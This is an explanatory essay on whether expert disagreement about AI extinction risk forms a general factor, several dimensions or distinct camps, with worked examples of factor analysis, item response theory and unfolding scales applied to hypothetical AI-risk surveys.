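# Measuring the structure of disagreement about AI risk

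## The disagreement and what it would mean for it to have a structure

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, how soon it might become capable of that, and what governments and companies should do about the risk. Those who worry usually fear that people will either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it, as *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains. Researchers who try to prevent a loss of control call their problem alignment, the task of giving an AI system the goals its makers intended.

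The usual shorthand for a person's view is P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Published figures range from almost 0% to almost 100%. In the figures Scribner collected in September 2026, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, put the chance at 99.99%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, put it between 10% and 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any such number a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

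These people are not all answering the same question. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The gap between 10% and 70% therefore comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from the different dates and conditions.

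### Timelines, risk and strategy

Beliefs about timelines, risk and strategy are worth separating. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A belief about risk concerns how likely a disaster is, and a belief about strategy concerns what anyone should do.

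People can agree on one of these and disagree on another. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes two schools of thought that largely share a timeline. Both expect AI to surpass the best human minds fairly soon, with some forecasts as early as 2026 to 2029. One school expects the AI's operators to keep control of it and gain military dominance, while the other expects humanity to lose control and probably die out.

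An estimate of the risk also doesn't determine a strategy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, and Anthropic builds frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the same estimate in arguing for a halt to the race. People can also act without a settled view of the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes being too uncertain to argue for any particular view, but joining the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes were high.

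### What a questionnaire can measure

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They ask many questions and look at how the answers correlate. An item is a question or statement that a respondent answers or rates. A latent variable is an unobserved trait, such as general worry about AI, that researchers infer from several items. A dimension is a latent variable on which people differ by degree, as they do in height. A camp is a group of respondents whose whole pattern of answers differs in kind from that of other groups, much as native languages do.

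A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives consistent results, either when the same person answers again later or when different items aimed at the same trait agree. Single P(doom) figures do not look very consistent. Scribner reports 10–20% for Hinton, but Amadori and colleagues list 50%. The figures alone don't show whether Hinton changed his mind, answered two different questions, or never had a settled number.

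Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. A person who gives the same P(doom) every month for years is giving a reliable answer, but that answer could still reflect a gloomy temperament or the opinion of friends more than any judgement about AI. It would then be poor evidence of what the person believes about the technology.

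### Four hypotheses

Suppose several hundred people answer twenty survey items about when AGI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well governments can cope and which policies they favour. Their answers might form any of four broad patterns.

On the first account, a single general factor explains much of the correlation among all the items. Pessimists about alignment would also be pessimistic about governments and would expect AGI sooner. Every pair of items would correlate, but most of those correlations would disappear among people with the same overall level of worry. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online studies of reasoning and belief, found something like this when its factor analysis of answers to 16 questions about AI concerns produced one strongly dominant factor. But those questions included topics such as job losses and plagiarism, and being concerned about many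 things is different from making uniformly pessimistic forecasts.

If the disagreement has several separate dimensions, the correlations should come in blocks. Items about timelines would correlate with one another, and so would items about governance, but knowing a person's timeline would do little to predict their faith in governments. There would be people with every combination of views, including some who expect AGI within two years and think it will be easy to control.

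If people fell into distinct camps, most respondents would cluster around a few typical sets of answers, with few people in between, and some combinations of answers would hardly occur. Writers on AI often assume that such camps exist. Amadori and colleagues describe three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economic or political order. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, also find three groups: existential risk proponents, accelerationists who want to unleash the technology, and critical scholars who stress the harms AI does now. Only the group that fears extinction appears in both lists. Both lists are based on published texts, and people who write manifestos are likely to hold sharper and more consistent views than people who do not. Amadori and colleagues,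 two of whom work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, acknowledge that the boundaries between their doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge between them.

The remaining possibility is that the disagreement has little structure. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well a person's answer on one issue predicts their answer on another, and here constraint would be low everywhere. Even two items with nearly the same meaning would correlate weakly, and people's answers would change if they took the survey again. This is plausible because someone who has never thought about the probability of extinction will still enter a number. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for experts too, a probability given in a survey is weak evidence that the person holds the outcome in mind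 "in anything like a stable way".

The accounts can be combined, since a general factor can sit above several narrower dimensions. They can also produce similar correlations. If one camp expects early and dangerous AI and another expects late and harmless AI, timelines and risk will correlate across the whole sample even if they are unrelated within each camp. A table of correlations is not enough to distinguish that case from a general factor.

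### Heninger's general factor of doom

Jeffrey Heninger, then at the research group AI Impacts, introduced the general-factor account to the AI debate in November 2022, after reading about a survey of climate experts. The survey had 723 respondents from 153 countries (Future Earth, *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?*, 2019). Experts who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, than their less pessimistic colleagues. Heninger thought this was backwards, because people who expect the worst ought to be more willing to consider other remedies (*Against a General Factor of Doom*, 2022). He guessed that each expert first decides how bad things are overall, then answers every specific question from that general feeling.

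The climate survey gives the idea only weak support. Astrid Dannenberg, who ran it with Sonja Zitzelsberger, was just as surprised by the result. But in *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg reports that the pattern reversed for damage to experts' own countries. Those who expected large losses there were more open to geoengineering. If a single feeling of doom explained the answers, the pattern should have been the same in both cases. A commenter on Heninger's essay also offered a simpler explanation, that experts who are counting on emissions cuts may see geoengineering as a rival to that plan.

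Heninger's real interest was in AI, and the essay lists nine questions that bear on doom:

1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI?
2. How abrupt will the "takeoff" be, the rise from AGI to far more capable systems?
3. How fragile are good values? Would a slightly different ethical system be about as good?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a system of values?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, so that it accepts correction from people?
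6. Will simple failures of alignment come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem?
8. How hard is it to design good rules for research on AI capabilities?
9. How hard is it to put such rules into force?

Heninger had the impression, offered without data, that many people's answers to these questions correlate. That would be suspicious because some of the subjects have little to do with each other. The fragility of values is a matter for ethics, corrigibility is an engineering problem, and the enforcement of rules depends on states and companies. Some pairs of answers might well go together, but people with different theories of AI would expect different pairs to correlate. One person might sort the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", and expect correlations only within each set. Another might think that people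 and AGI are so unlike that you can't learn anything about aligning AGI from governing people. Nine questions make 36 pairs, and if each question has a gloomy and a hopeful answer, there are 512 possible combinations. If most people's answers were nearly all gloomy or nearly all hopeful, a shared mood would be a more natural explanation than hundreds of separate judgements that happened to agree.

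Heninger also thought this was a bad habit. The version of *Against a general factor of doom* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, ends with an example from the pandemic. Scientists designed a good vaccine in two days, which was better than Heninger had expected, while public health agencies did worse than expected. Anyone who forecast both with the same level of pessimism would have got at least one wrong.

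The essay's only test is informal. Heninger looked for correlations between answers to three pairs of questions from a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. The first pair was the chance that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after human-level AI, and the year by which the respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. The second was the chance of vastly smarter AI within two years of human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI within twenty years. The third was the chance of extinction through loss of control, and the chance of human-level AI within ten years. None of the pairs looked correlated.

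This is weak evidence. Heninger reports no correlation coefficients, and the respondents were machine-learning researchers in general, whereas the hypothesis was about people who work on AI safety. All three pairs include a timeline question, so the check tests only whether timelines correlate with other beliefs, and not whether, say, beliefs about alignment correlate with beliefs about governance. A missing correlation also fits two of the four hypotheses equally well, so Heninger could not tell whether the researchers use several detailed models of the future or "don't even have a simple model".

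The main reply to Heninger is that some of these beliefs ought to correlate. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on Heninger's essay that short timelines and fast takeoff both raise the risk because they leave less time to prepare and to correct mistakes. Richard Korzekwa, who has worked on the AI Impacts surveys, looked for beliefs that no such logic connects. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive suddenly and almost by default has reason to be pessimistic about alignment and coordination, but not obviously to think that the cost of computing will keep falling on trend, or that a serious effort to prevent AGI would be sure to fail. Kokotajlo agreed that such beliefs should correlate only mildly with timelines and takeoff, and that measuring how strongly they do in practice would show how much a general doom factor biases people. This is a better test than Heninger's original one because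 it looks for correlation beyond what the arguments justify.

The commenter leogao answered all nine questions, mostly pessimistically, and attributed the pessimism to a single underlying model of how AI will develop. But leogao did not expect teaching an AGI a value system to be hard, and thought good governance rules would be relatively easy to design, apart from the problem of enforcing them.

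### Axes that others have proposed

Several people have drawn up their own lists of dimensions. Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, offers five questions to replace P(doom) in conversation:

- the year in which transformative AI arrives;
- the probability that AI gradually disempowers humanity before 2050 if there is no further regulation;
- whether the main danger is bad actors or AI systems themselves;
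- how heavily governments should regulate;
- whether leading companies should have to open-source their models.

Ango's *AI speculation* also uses five axes. It shares timeline and centralisation with Dahlgren, but adds the speed of takeoff and a choice between human-centred, life-centred and God-centred outlooks. A LessWrong quiz, *Survey: Mapping AI beliefs across six dimensions*, places people on six scales, including one on whether artificial systems could ever be conscious.

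None of these proposals comes with evidence that people's views differ in the ways it describes. A quiz with six scales will give everyone six scores even if the respondents differ in only one way. The six-scale quiz began as a pilot, and its makers do not appear to have published any results.

Another LessWrong user suggested fixing this by asking about many specific beliefs and running a factor analysis, a method that looks for the dimensions behind a set of correlations. The closest later project is by a user called tailcalled, who got 20 items into the forum's census, but they were not about AI risk. In *Opinions survey with rationalism score at the end*, tailcalled explains that they came from a pool of about 1,000 items on beliefs in various domains, which had grown out of questions about the role of different jobs in society. In the comments on *Opinions survey 2 with rationalism score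 at the end*, tailcalled said that the results would take some time to write up, and no write-up seems to have appeared.

### Why the answer matters

The structure of the disagreement affects how one should summarise expert opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Those figures could come from a smooth spread of opinion with a long tail of worried researchers, or from two camps, for example if four fifths answered 5% and the rest answered 61%. With two such camps, the mean would match nobody's answer, and it would be misleading to report that "experts put the risk at 16%".

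The structure of the disagreement also affects whether evidence could settle it. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. If people build their overall view from separate judgements about timelines, alignment and governance, those questions are cruxes, and progress on one should change that view. If they start from a feeling and fit the judgements to it, the same evidence may change one judgement without changing their conclusion. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a 2026 tool that breaks P(doom) into a tree of threats, lets users set a probability for each, and tests how sensitive the total is to their assumptions. The sensitivity test is informative when users judge the branches one at a time, but if they adjust the branches until the total looks right, it mostly returns the number they started with.

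The structure of the disagreement also bears on whether P(doom) is worth asking for. Harford doubts that it is, and retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to what form it would take. Their forecast could have been exactly right without warning them about laptops. If a general factor lies behind people's views on AI, P(doom) is a crude but efficient summary, because it predicts most of their other views. If there are several dimensions, two people who both say 20% may disagree about when the danger will come, whether it lies in the machines or in their users, and whether to stop building the machines.

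## How scaling methods turn answers into dimensions

A scaling method converts people's answers to a set of items into positions on one or more dimensions. Psychologists and sociologists devised four influential methods between the 1920s and the 1960s. They rest on different assumptions about why someone agrees with a statement, and a researcher who picks the wrong assumption can find two dimensions where there is only one.

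### Four kinds of attitude scale

In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone compared an expressed opinion to a thermometer reading, an imperfect index of the attitude behind it. Opinions about the prohibition of alcohol differ in many ways at once, so his method first requires the researcher to choose one aspect that varies by degree, such as how far the state should restrict drinking.

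The researcher then collects 100 to 150 statements covering every degree of opinion, trims the list, and gives it to two or three hundred readers. The readers sort the statements into eleven piles, from the most strongly favourable to the most strongly opposed, without reporting their own views. Each statement's scale value is the median of the readers' placements. The researcher drops statements that readers scatter over many piles and keeps twenty or thirty that are spaced evenly along the scale. Respondents mark every statement they agree with, and their score is the average scale value of those statements.

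Some statements are on the right topic but don't help measure attitudes, because people with opposing attitudes can agree with them. One of Thurstone's examples was that war is an incentive to inventive genius, which a pacifist could accept as a fact. "AI will help chemists discover drugs" would have the same fault in a scale of attitudes to AI, since people who want to halt AI research may well agree with it.

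Rensis Likert did away with the panel of readers in 1932. Respondents rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher scores the ratings from 1 to 5, reverses the scores of statements that point the other way, and adds them up. The method is quick, and most attitude surveys still use it. It assumes that stronger agreement with a statement always means more of the attitude. It also requires all respondents to use the answer categories in the same way for every statement. In *A Comparison Between the Rating Scale Model and Dual Scaling*, Cheung and Mooi question whether respondents do this and whether the neutral answer belongs in the middle of the scale.

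Louis Guttman used statements that are progressively harder to accept. Suppose a survey asks whether AI will cause some fatal accidents, whether it will cause a disaster that kills a million people, and whether it will cause human extinction. Anyone who expects extinction should say yes to all three. Five yes-or-no items allow 32 patterns of answers, but only six fit a perfect cumulative scale: no items accepted, the mildest one, the mildest two, and so on. If a person's answers fit the scale, you can work out exactly which items they accepted from the number of yeses. In a 1944 passage excerpted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), Guttman described sorting such answers into a chart with a row for each type of person and a column for each possible answer. A single quantity can account for all the answers if and only if the marks form a parallelogram.

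Few real sets of answers are that tidy. The encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale* reports that researchers now almost never build attitude scales this way. But Likert's sums and most later statistical models still use the cumulative assumption.

Clyde Coombs started from a different assumption, that people agree with statements close to their own position and reject those too far away on either side. Thurstone had also expected a moderate pacifist to reject both militarist and extreme pacifist statements. Andrich's *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences* gives the example "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not". Both committed abolitionists and enthusiastic supporters of the death penalty reject it. Their two kinds of disagreement are folded into one answer, and Coombs called separating them "unfolding".

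"AGI should be built, but not soon" is an item of this kind. People who think nobody should ever build AGI will disagree with it, and so will people who want it next year. On a Likert scale of support for building AGI, both groups would get the lowest score for that item, so it would hardly correlate with the rest of the scale. A researcher following the usual procedure would delete it, although it exactly describes the view of many moderates.

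Real answers do behave like this. Van Schuur (1993), in *Unfolding Models for Pick Any/n Data*, compares several analyses of 600 Austrians' responses to five statements about nuclear energy. One analysis sorted the respondents into four groups, from most favourable to most opposed. Agreement with the middle statement rose and then fell across the groups, at 77%, 97%, 73% and 0%. Agreement with the most hostile statement only rose, from 0% to 100%. The answers of 19% of respondents violated the strict unfolding model, but this fell to 3% when one poorly fitting statement was excluded.

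For AI surveys, the right assumption depends on how the items are worded. Items about how bad things could get are probably cumulative, because someone who expects extinction also expects lesser harm. Items that state a compromise on policy are more likely to fit an unfolding model.

### The common factor model

Most researchers who want to get from ratings to dimensions use the common factor model. If the answers and the latent variable are both on a standard scale, with a mean of zero and a variance of one, the model for a single item is:

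answer = loading × latent variable + error

The loading is the strength of the link between the item and the latent variable, usually between −1 and 1. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a careless click or a quirk of wording that no other item shares. If the errors of two items are unrelated, the items correlate only because both depend on the latent variable, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If the two items instead depend on different latent variables, that product is multiplied by the correlation between those variables.

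An invented survey has six items. Three are about speed: AGI will arrive by 2035, AI will go from human level to far beyond it within two years, and AI is improving faster than most people realise. The other three are about danger: people will lose control of advanced AI, AGI would be very hard to make safe, and AI could kill most of humanity. Speed and danger are the two latent variables, called factors in this kind of analysis. Each item has a loading of 0.7 on its own factor, and the factors correlate at 0.3. Two items on the same factor therefore correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while a speed item and a danger item correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147.

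Even with loadings this high, the factor explains only 49% of the variance in each item, and the other 51% is error. This is one reason to be cautious about a single survey question, such as one asking for someone's P(doom). If it behaved like one of these items, about half of the variation between people's answers would be unrelated to the belief the researcher wanted to measure.

### Exploratory factor analysis, step by step

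In a real survey nobody knows the loadings, so the researcher has to estimate them from the answers.

The analysis starts with the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of items. Ordinary Pearson correlations treat the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Polychoric correlations avoid this by treating each rating as a rough report of a continuous opinion and estimating how strongly two such opinions correlate. But they assume that the opinions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

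Next the researcher decides how many factors there are, usually from the eigenvalues of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance that one weighted combination of the answers captures, where each item contributes a variance of 1. Six unrelated items would have six eigenvalues of 1, and six items with identical answers would have one eigenvalue of 6 and five of zero. In the invented survey, adding up all the answers gives an eigenvalue of 1 + (2 × 0.49) + (3 × 0.147), or about 2.42. Subtracting the danger answers from the speed answers gives 1 + (2 × 0.49) − (3 × 0.147), or about 1.54. The other four eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

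Random answers also produce some eigenvalues above 1, because a few items will correlate by chance. Parallel analysis therefore generates many sets of random data with the same number of people and items, and the researcher keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random data. With 500 respondents and six items, the largest random eigenvalues would be only a little above 1, so the researcher would keep the factors with eigenvalues of 2.42 and 1.54 and drop the one with 0.51, leaving two factors, which is the correct number.

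Factor analysis can find more dimensions than the answers contain. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, tested how often this happens by simulating 2,400 sets of answers to five-point items, each with 2,000 respondents and a single true dimension. They varied the number of items, the amount of noise and the spread of opinion. With Pearson correlations, parallel analysis found too many factors in 3% or fewer of the sets with five items. With ten items, it did so in 36% of sets when opinion followed a normal distribution and 43% when the distribution was skewed. Polychoric correlations cut those last two figures to 5% and 16%. A cruder rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 and is still the default in some popular software, found too many in up to 63% of sets. Extra noise slightly lowered the risk, so the simulations may overstate it for surveys whose respondents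 answer less consistently.

The researcher then chooses a rotation. Many different sets of loadings produce exactly the same correlations, and rotation means moving from one set to another that is easier to read. The three solutions below for the six items all give correlations of 0.49 within each set of items and 0.147 between the sets, apart from rounding.

| Solution | Speed items: loadings on factors 1 and 2 | Danger items: loadings on factors 1 and 2 |
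|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 0.56 and 0.41 | 0.56 and −0.41 |
| Rotated, factors uncorrelated | 0.69 and 0.11 | 0.11 and 0.69 |
| Rotated, factors correlated at 0.3 | 0.70 and 0 | 0 and 0.70 |

Before rotation, factor 1 looks like a general factor, because all six items load on it equally. The bottom row has two modestly correlated factors and no general factor. Both descriptions fit the data equally well. Most researchers would prefer the bottom row, because each item there depends on only one factor.

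Whenever all the items in a survey correlate positively, the first combination that the analysis extracts has positive weights on every item. Finding such a combination is therefore only weak evidence for Heninger's idea of a general factor of doom. Better evidence is how much of the variance the combination accounts for and how much correlation remains between the items after removing it.

Finally, the researcher reads the items that load on each factor and gives the factor a name. A factor can be easy to interpret even when it reflects nothing real. Van der Eijk and Rose describe a demonstration by Budaev, who took factors from random, uncorrelated variables and found that they were easy to explain from the existing literature. The choice of items also affects which factors appear. A survey with no questions about governments can't reveal a dimension of trust in governments, and four near-copies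 of the same question will form a factor of their own. Sorting respondents into camps requires methods other than factor analysis.

### Confirmatory analysis

Exploratory analysis will partly fit chance patterns in one sample, so a careful researcher tests the result on new people or on half of the sample set aside at the start. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher states in advance which items load on which factors, estimates the loadings, and compares the correlations the model implies with the observed ones.

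A one-factor model would fail this test in the six-item survey. If every item had the same loading, the model would predict a correlation of about 0.28 for every pair, about 0.21 too low within each set and 0.14 too high between the sets. Researchers often summarize such misfit with the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). As a rule of thumb, values below 0.05 are acceptable and values above 0.10 are poor.

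These tests have their own bias when the data are ratings. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated data that always had one underlying factor. On each of three common measures of fit, a confirmatory analysis would still have rejected the one-factor model in most of the data sets, whatever the number of items or the distribution of opinion. The exploratory one-factor models had an average RMSEA of about 0.19, and adding an unnecessary second factor brought it below 0.09. A finding that two factors "fit better" than one is therefore weak evidence for a second factor. *unidim*, a paper on an index of how well a set of items measures one thing, cites Roderick McDonald's advice to ask how well a one-factor model fits instead of whether the items are strictly one-dimensional. The sizes of the loadings and of the correlation between factors are usually more informative than whether a model passes or fails.

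### Alpha and omega

Many survey papers skip all this and report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability based on how well the items agree with one another. For standardised answers, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The six-item survey has 15 pairs of items. Six pairs correlate at 0.49 and nine at 0.147, so the average is 0.284 and alpha is about 0.70, which many researchers accept as adequate, even though the survey measures two things that are only weakly related. A single factor could produce the same alpha by making every pair correlate at 0.284. Adding items makes alpha more misleading. Ten items on speed and ten on danger, with the same loadings, would have an alpha of 0.90. Van der Eijk and Rose complain that methodologists have often warned against using alpha to test whether a scale measures one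 thing, and that applied researchers often ignore them.

Omega is a better guide because it starts from a factor model. Omega total is the share of the variance in the summed score that comes from all the factors together, and in the six-item survey it is 0.79. Omega hierarchical is the share that comes from a single general factor. If a general factor explains the correlation between speed and danger and affects both equally, omega hierarchical is only 0.36. A sum of the six answers labeled "AI worry" would then be fairly consistent, but only about a third of its variance would reflect what beliefs about speed and danger have in common.

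### Item response theory

Factor analysis treats a rating as a measurement with an error attached. Item response theory instead models the probability of each possible answer, given the respondent's position on the latent variable. Its simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each person a position θ and each item a position *b* on the same scale:

probability of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

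In the Rasch model, a person at the same point on the scale as an item has a 50% chance of agreeing with it. The chance is 73% for a person one unit higher and 88% for a person two units higher. The model adds chance to Guttman's cumulative scale, so a very worried person will usually accept the mild items but may occasionally reject one. If the model fits, the number of items a person accepts contains all the information that their answers give about their position, which justifies adding up the answers.

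Fumiko Samejima's graded response model handles ratings with several categories. Each item has a discrimination, *a*, which is similar to a loading, and a threshold between each pair of neighbouring categories. The probability of answering in a given category or higher follows a curve like Rasch's, and *a* sets its steepness. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5. A respondent at position 1 has a 50% chance of choosing "agree" or "strongly agree", and a 9.5% chance of choosing "strongly agree". The chance of choosing "agree" is the difference, about 40%.

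These models extend factor analysis by giving each item a location on the scale, so an item that few people agree with need not be mistaken for one that is weakly related to the dimension. They also show where on the scale a survey is precise, because each item is most informative about people near its thresholds. A questionnaire of mild statements, such as "AI carries some risks", could separate the unconcerned from the concerned, but it could barely distinguish someone with a P(doom) of 10% from someone at 90%, since both would agree with everything.

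Both models are still cumulative, so neither suits an item that people reject from both sides. Andrich's model suits such items because it treats disagreement as two hidden answers, "I am below this statement" and "I am above it", and adds their probabilities. If *d* is the distance between person and statement, and *u* sets how wide a range of people tend to agree with the statement, the chance of agreeing is e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*d* + e^−*d*). When *u* is 2, that chance is 79% for someone at the statement itself, about 50% at a distance of two units, and 12% at four units, whichever side the person is on.

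That symmetry makes unfolding harder to use. Someone who agrees with three statements could be at either end of the scale, so a count of agreements no longer gives a position. Andrich recommends that researchers write down the expected order of the statements before looking at the data. Different unfolding models can also give different results. Van Schuur reports on two samples of 300 Dutch people who gave their opinions on car use, one before a government information campaign and one after. Some analysts found a significant shift in opinion between the samples, while others using the same answers did not.

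### Whether a scale means the same thing in different groups

Thurstone thought that a scale "must transcend the group measured", just as a yardstick must measure rugs and pictures in the same way. He proposed testing this by building one scale from the judgements of militarists and another from the judgements of pacifists, and seeing whether the statements got the same values on both.

The modern version of this requirement is measurement invariance, which means that items relate to the latent variable in the same way across groups. Researchers usually test it in stages, checking first that the same items go with the same factors in each group, then that the loadings are equal, and then that people at the same point on the latent variable give the same average answer to each item, whatever their group. They need to establish the last condition before comparing the groups' average scores.

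Psychologists call it differential item functioning when people with the same attitude answer an item differently because of the group they belong to. "AI systems will often behave in ways their makers did not intend" might be an example. A machine-learning researcher could strongly agree because software bugs are routine, while a member of the public may read the item as a prediction that AI will rebel. If researchers score half a point higher on each of two items in a six-item scale for reasons like this, their total will be a full point higher even though they are no more worried.

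Van der Eijk and Rose point out that even the number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on how widely opinion is spread in the population, because the spread changes the distribution of answers to the same items. So if a survey of the public gives two factors and a survey of AI researchers gives one, the researchers' opinions are not necessarily simpler.

### How false factors arise

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. In the six-item survey, it could account for the whole link between speed and danger. Suppose the two beliefs were unrelated, but every item had a loading of about 0.59 on its own belief and about 0.38 on a general habit of agreeing. The correlations would still be 0.49 within each set and 0.147 between the sets. No analysis of those six items could distinguish this case from a real link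 between the beliefs, because agreeing with any of the items means expecting faster or more dangerous AI.

Researchers usually correct for the habit of agreeing by wording half of the items the opposite way, such as "AGI would be easy to make safe". The habit then cancels out of the total score, but it can create a false factor. For example, six items about danger alone, three worded each way, might have loadings of 0.6 on worry and 0.4 on agreeing. After the researcher flips the scores of the reversed items, items worded the same way correlate at 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and items worded in opposite ways correlate at 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The two largest eigenvalues are 2.64 and 1.44. The single attitude looks much like the two separate beliefs of the original example, and a researcher might well name the factors "AI optimism" and "AI pessimism". Respondents who read too quickly and miss a "not"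 have a similar effect. A confirmatory model can separate the attitude from the habit by including an extra factor for agreement, on which all the original unflipped answers load equally.

Skewed answers can make a factor analysis report too many dimensions, even if everyone answers carefully. Suppose 90% of people agree that AI will cause fatal accidents and 10% agree that it will cause human extinction, and that everyone in the 10% is also in the 90%. The two items form a perfect Guttman scale, yet their correlation is only 0.11. Two items that the same 10% of people accepted would correlate at 1. Items therefore tend to correlate most strongly with items of similar popularity, and a factor analysis may report "ordinary harms" and "extreme harms" as separate dimensions when people differ only in how worried they are. The effect can be large with five-point ratings too. Van der Eijk and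 Rose cite a case in which a true correlation of 0.75 appeared as 0.25 after researchers cut the variables into five categories with opposite skews. *Overfactoring in rating scale data* (Revuelta, Ximénez and Minaya, 2022) deals with the same problem in items whose average answer is close to the top or bottom of the scale. A simple check is whether the items on each factor have similar averages. If they do, popularity may be why the analysis grouped them.

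Unfolding items also produce an extra factor. Suppose a third of respondents accept only "nobody should ever build AGI", a third accept only "AGI should be built, but not soon", and a third accept only "companies should build AGI as fast as they can". These people differ along one dimension, from most opposed to most keen. Yet every pair of items correlates at −0.5, and the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which look like two equally important dimensions.

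Coombs and Kao warned about this extra factor in 1960. Van Schuur thinks researchers who ignored the warning have puzzled needlessly over why opposites such as liberalism and conservatism, or good and bad moods, seem to be independent. Van Schuur and Kiers (1994) make the same case at length in *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*. Spector and Brannick describe what they believe is a real example of this factor, in job satisfaction data, in *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales*. In *Measuring bipolar constructs but finding monopolar factors*, 298 people's answers to questions about their well-being also supported the unfolding explanation.

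Acquiescence can also put opposite statements on separate factors, so finding two such factors doesn't prove that the items unfold. A researcher can check by placing respondents on a scale using the other items, then plotting the share who agree with each moderate statement along that scale. Agreement will peak in the middle if the items unfold, but will keep rising or keep falling if they are cumulative.

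## How to tell dimensions of belief from groups of people

Factor analysis works from the correlations between items, and two camps can produce exactly the same correlations as a single dimension.

### How two camps imitate one factor

Suppose a share π of respondents belong to a worried camp and the rest to a relaxed one. The worried camp's average answer is higher by δ₁ on one item and by δ₂ on another. On the first item, the worried camp's average is then (1 − π)δ₁ above the mean for everyone, and the relaxed camp's average is πδ₁ below it. The same holds for the second item with δ₂. Covariance is the average product of people's distances from the two means. If the items are unrelated within each camp, only the camps' average distances contribute to it:

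covariance = π × (1 − π)δ₁ × (1 − π)δ₂ + (1 − π) × πδ₁ × πδ₂ = π(1 − π)δ₁δ₂

Suppose two equal camps differ by 1.5 within-camp standard deviations on every item, and the items are uncorrelated within each camp. The covariance between any two items is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.5625. Each item has a variance of 1 within the camps and 0.5625 between them, for a total of 1.5625, so every pair of items correlates at 0.5625 / 1.5625 = 0.36. A single factor with a loading of 0.6 on every item gives the same correlation, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

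The camps don't have to be equal in size. A minority of 10% that is 2.5 standard deviations from everyone else also gives a covariance of 0.5625 and a correlation of 0.36. So the same table of correlations fits a smooth spread of worry, an even split, and a small group of very alarmed people. Similarly, three camps can produce the same correlations as two factors. A survey that reports two worldviews among AI experts therefore needs to support the claim with evidence from the distribution of the answers, which a correlation mostly doesn't capture.

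### Looking for two peaks

The simplest check is to add up each person's answers and see whether the totals have two peaks. A single item often won't show them, because two bell curves of equal size and spread merge into one hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and the camps in the example are only 1.5 apart. Adding items helps because the gap between the camps grows faster than the spread within them. Over six items the gap is 9 points and the spread is √6, so the camps are about 3.7 standard deviations apart and the two peaks are obvious. This assumes that answers are uncorrelated within each camp. If they correlate at 0.5, the spread is larger, the camps are just under two standard deviations apart, and the peaks merge.

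Formal tests calculate a statistic from a single set of scores. The dip test measures how far the scores depart from the closest distribution with one peak. The bimodality coefficient is quicker to calculate. It is the squared skewness plus 1, divided by the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Values above about 0.556 suggest two peaks, but skewed answers with only one peak can also score above this. This can happen, for example, when people's P(doom) figures are most common near 0% and thin out steadily towards 100%, with a mean of 20%.

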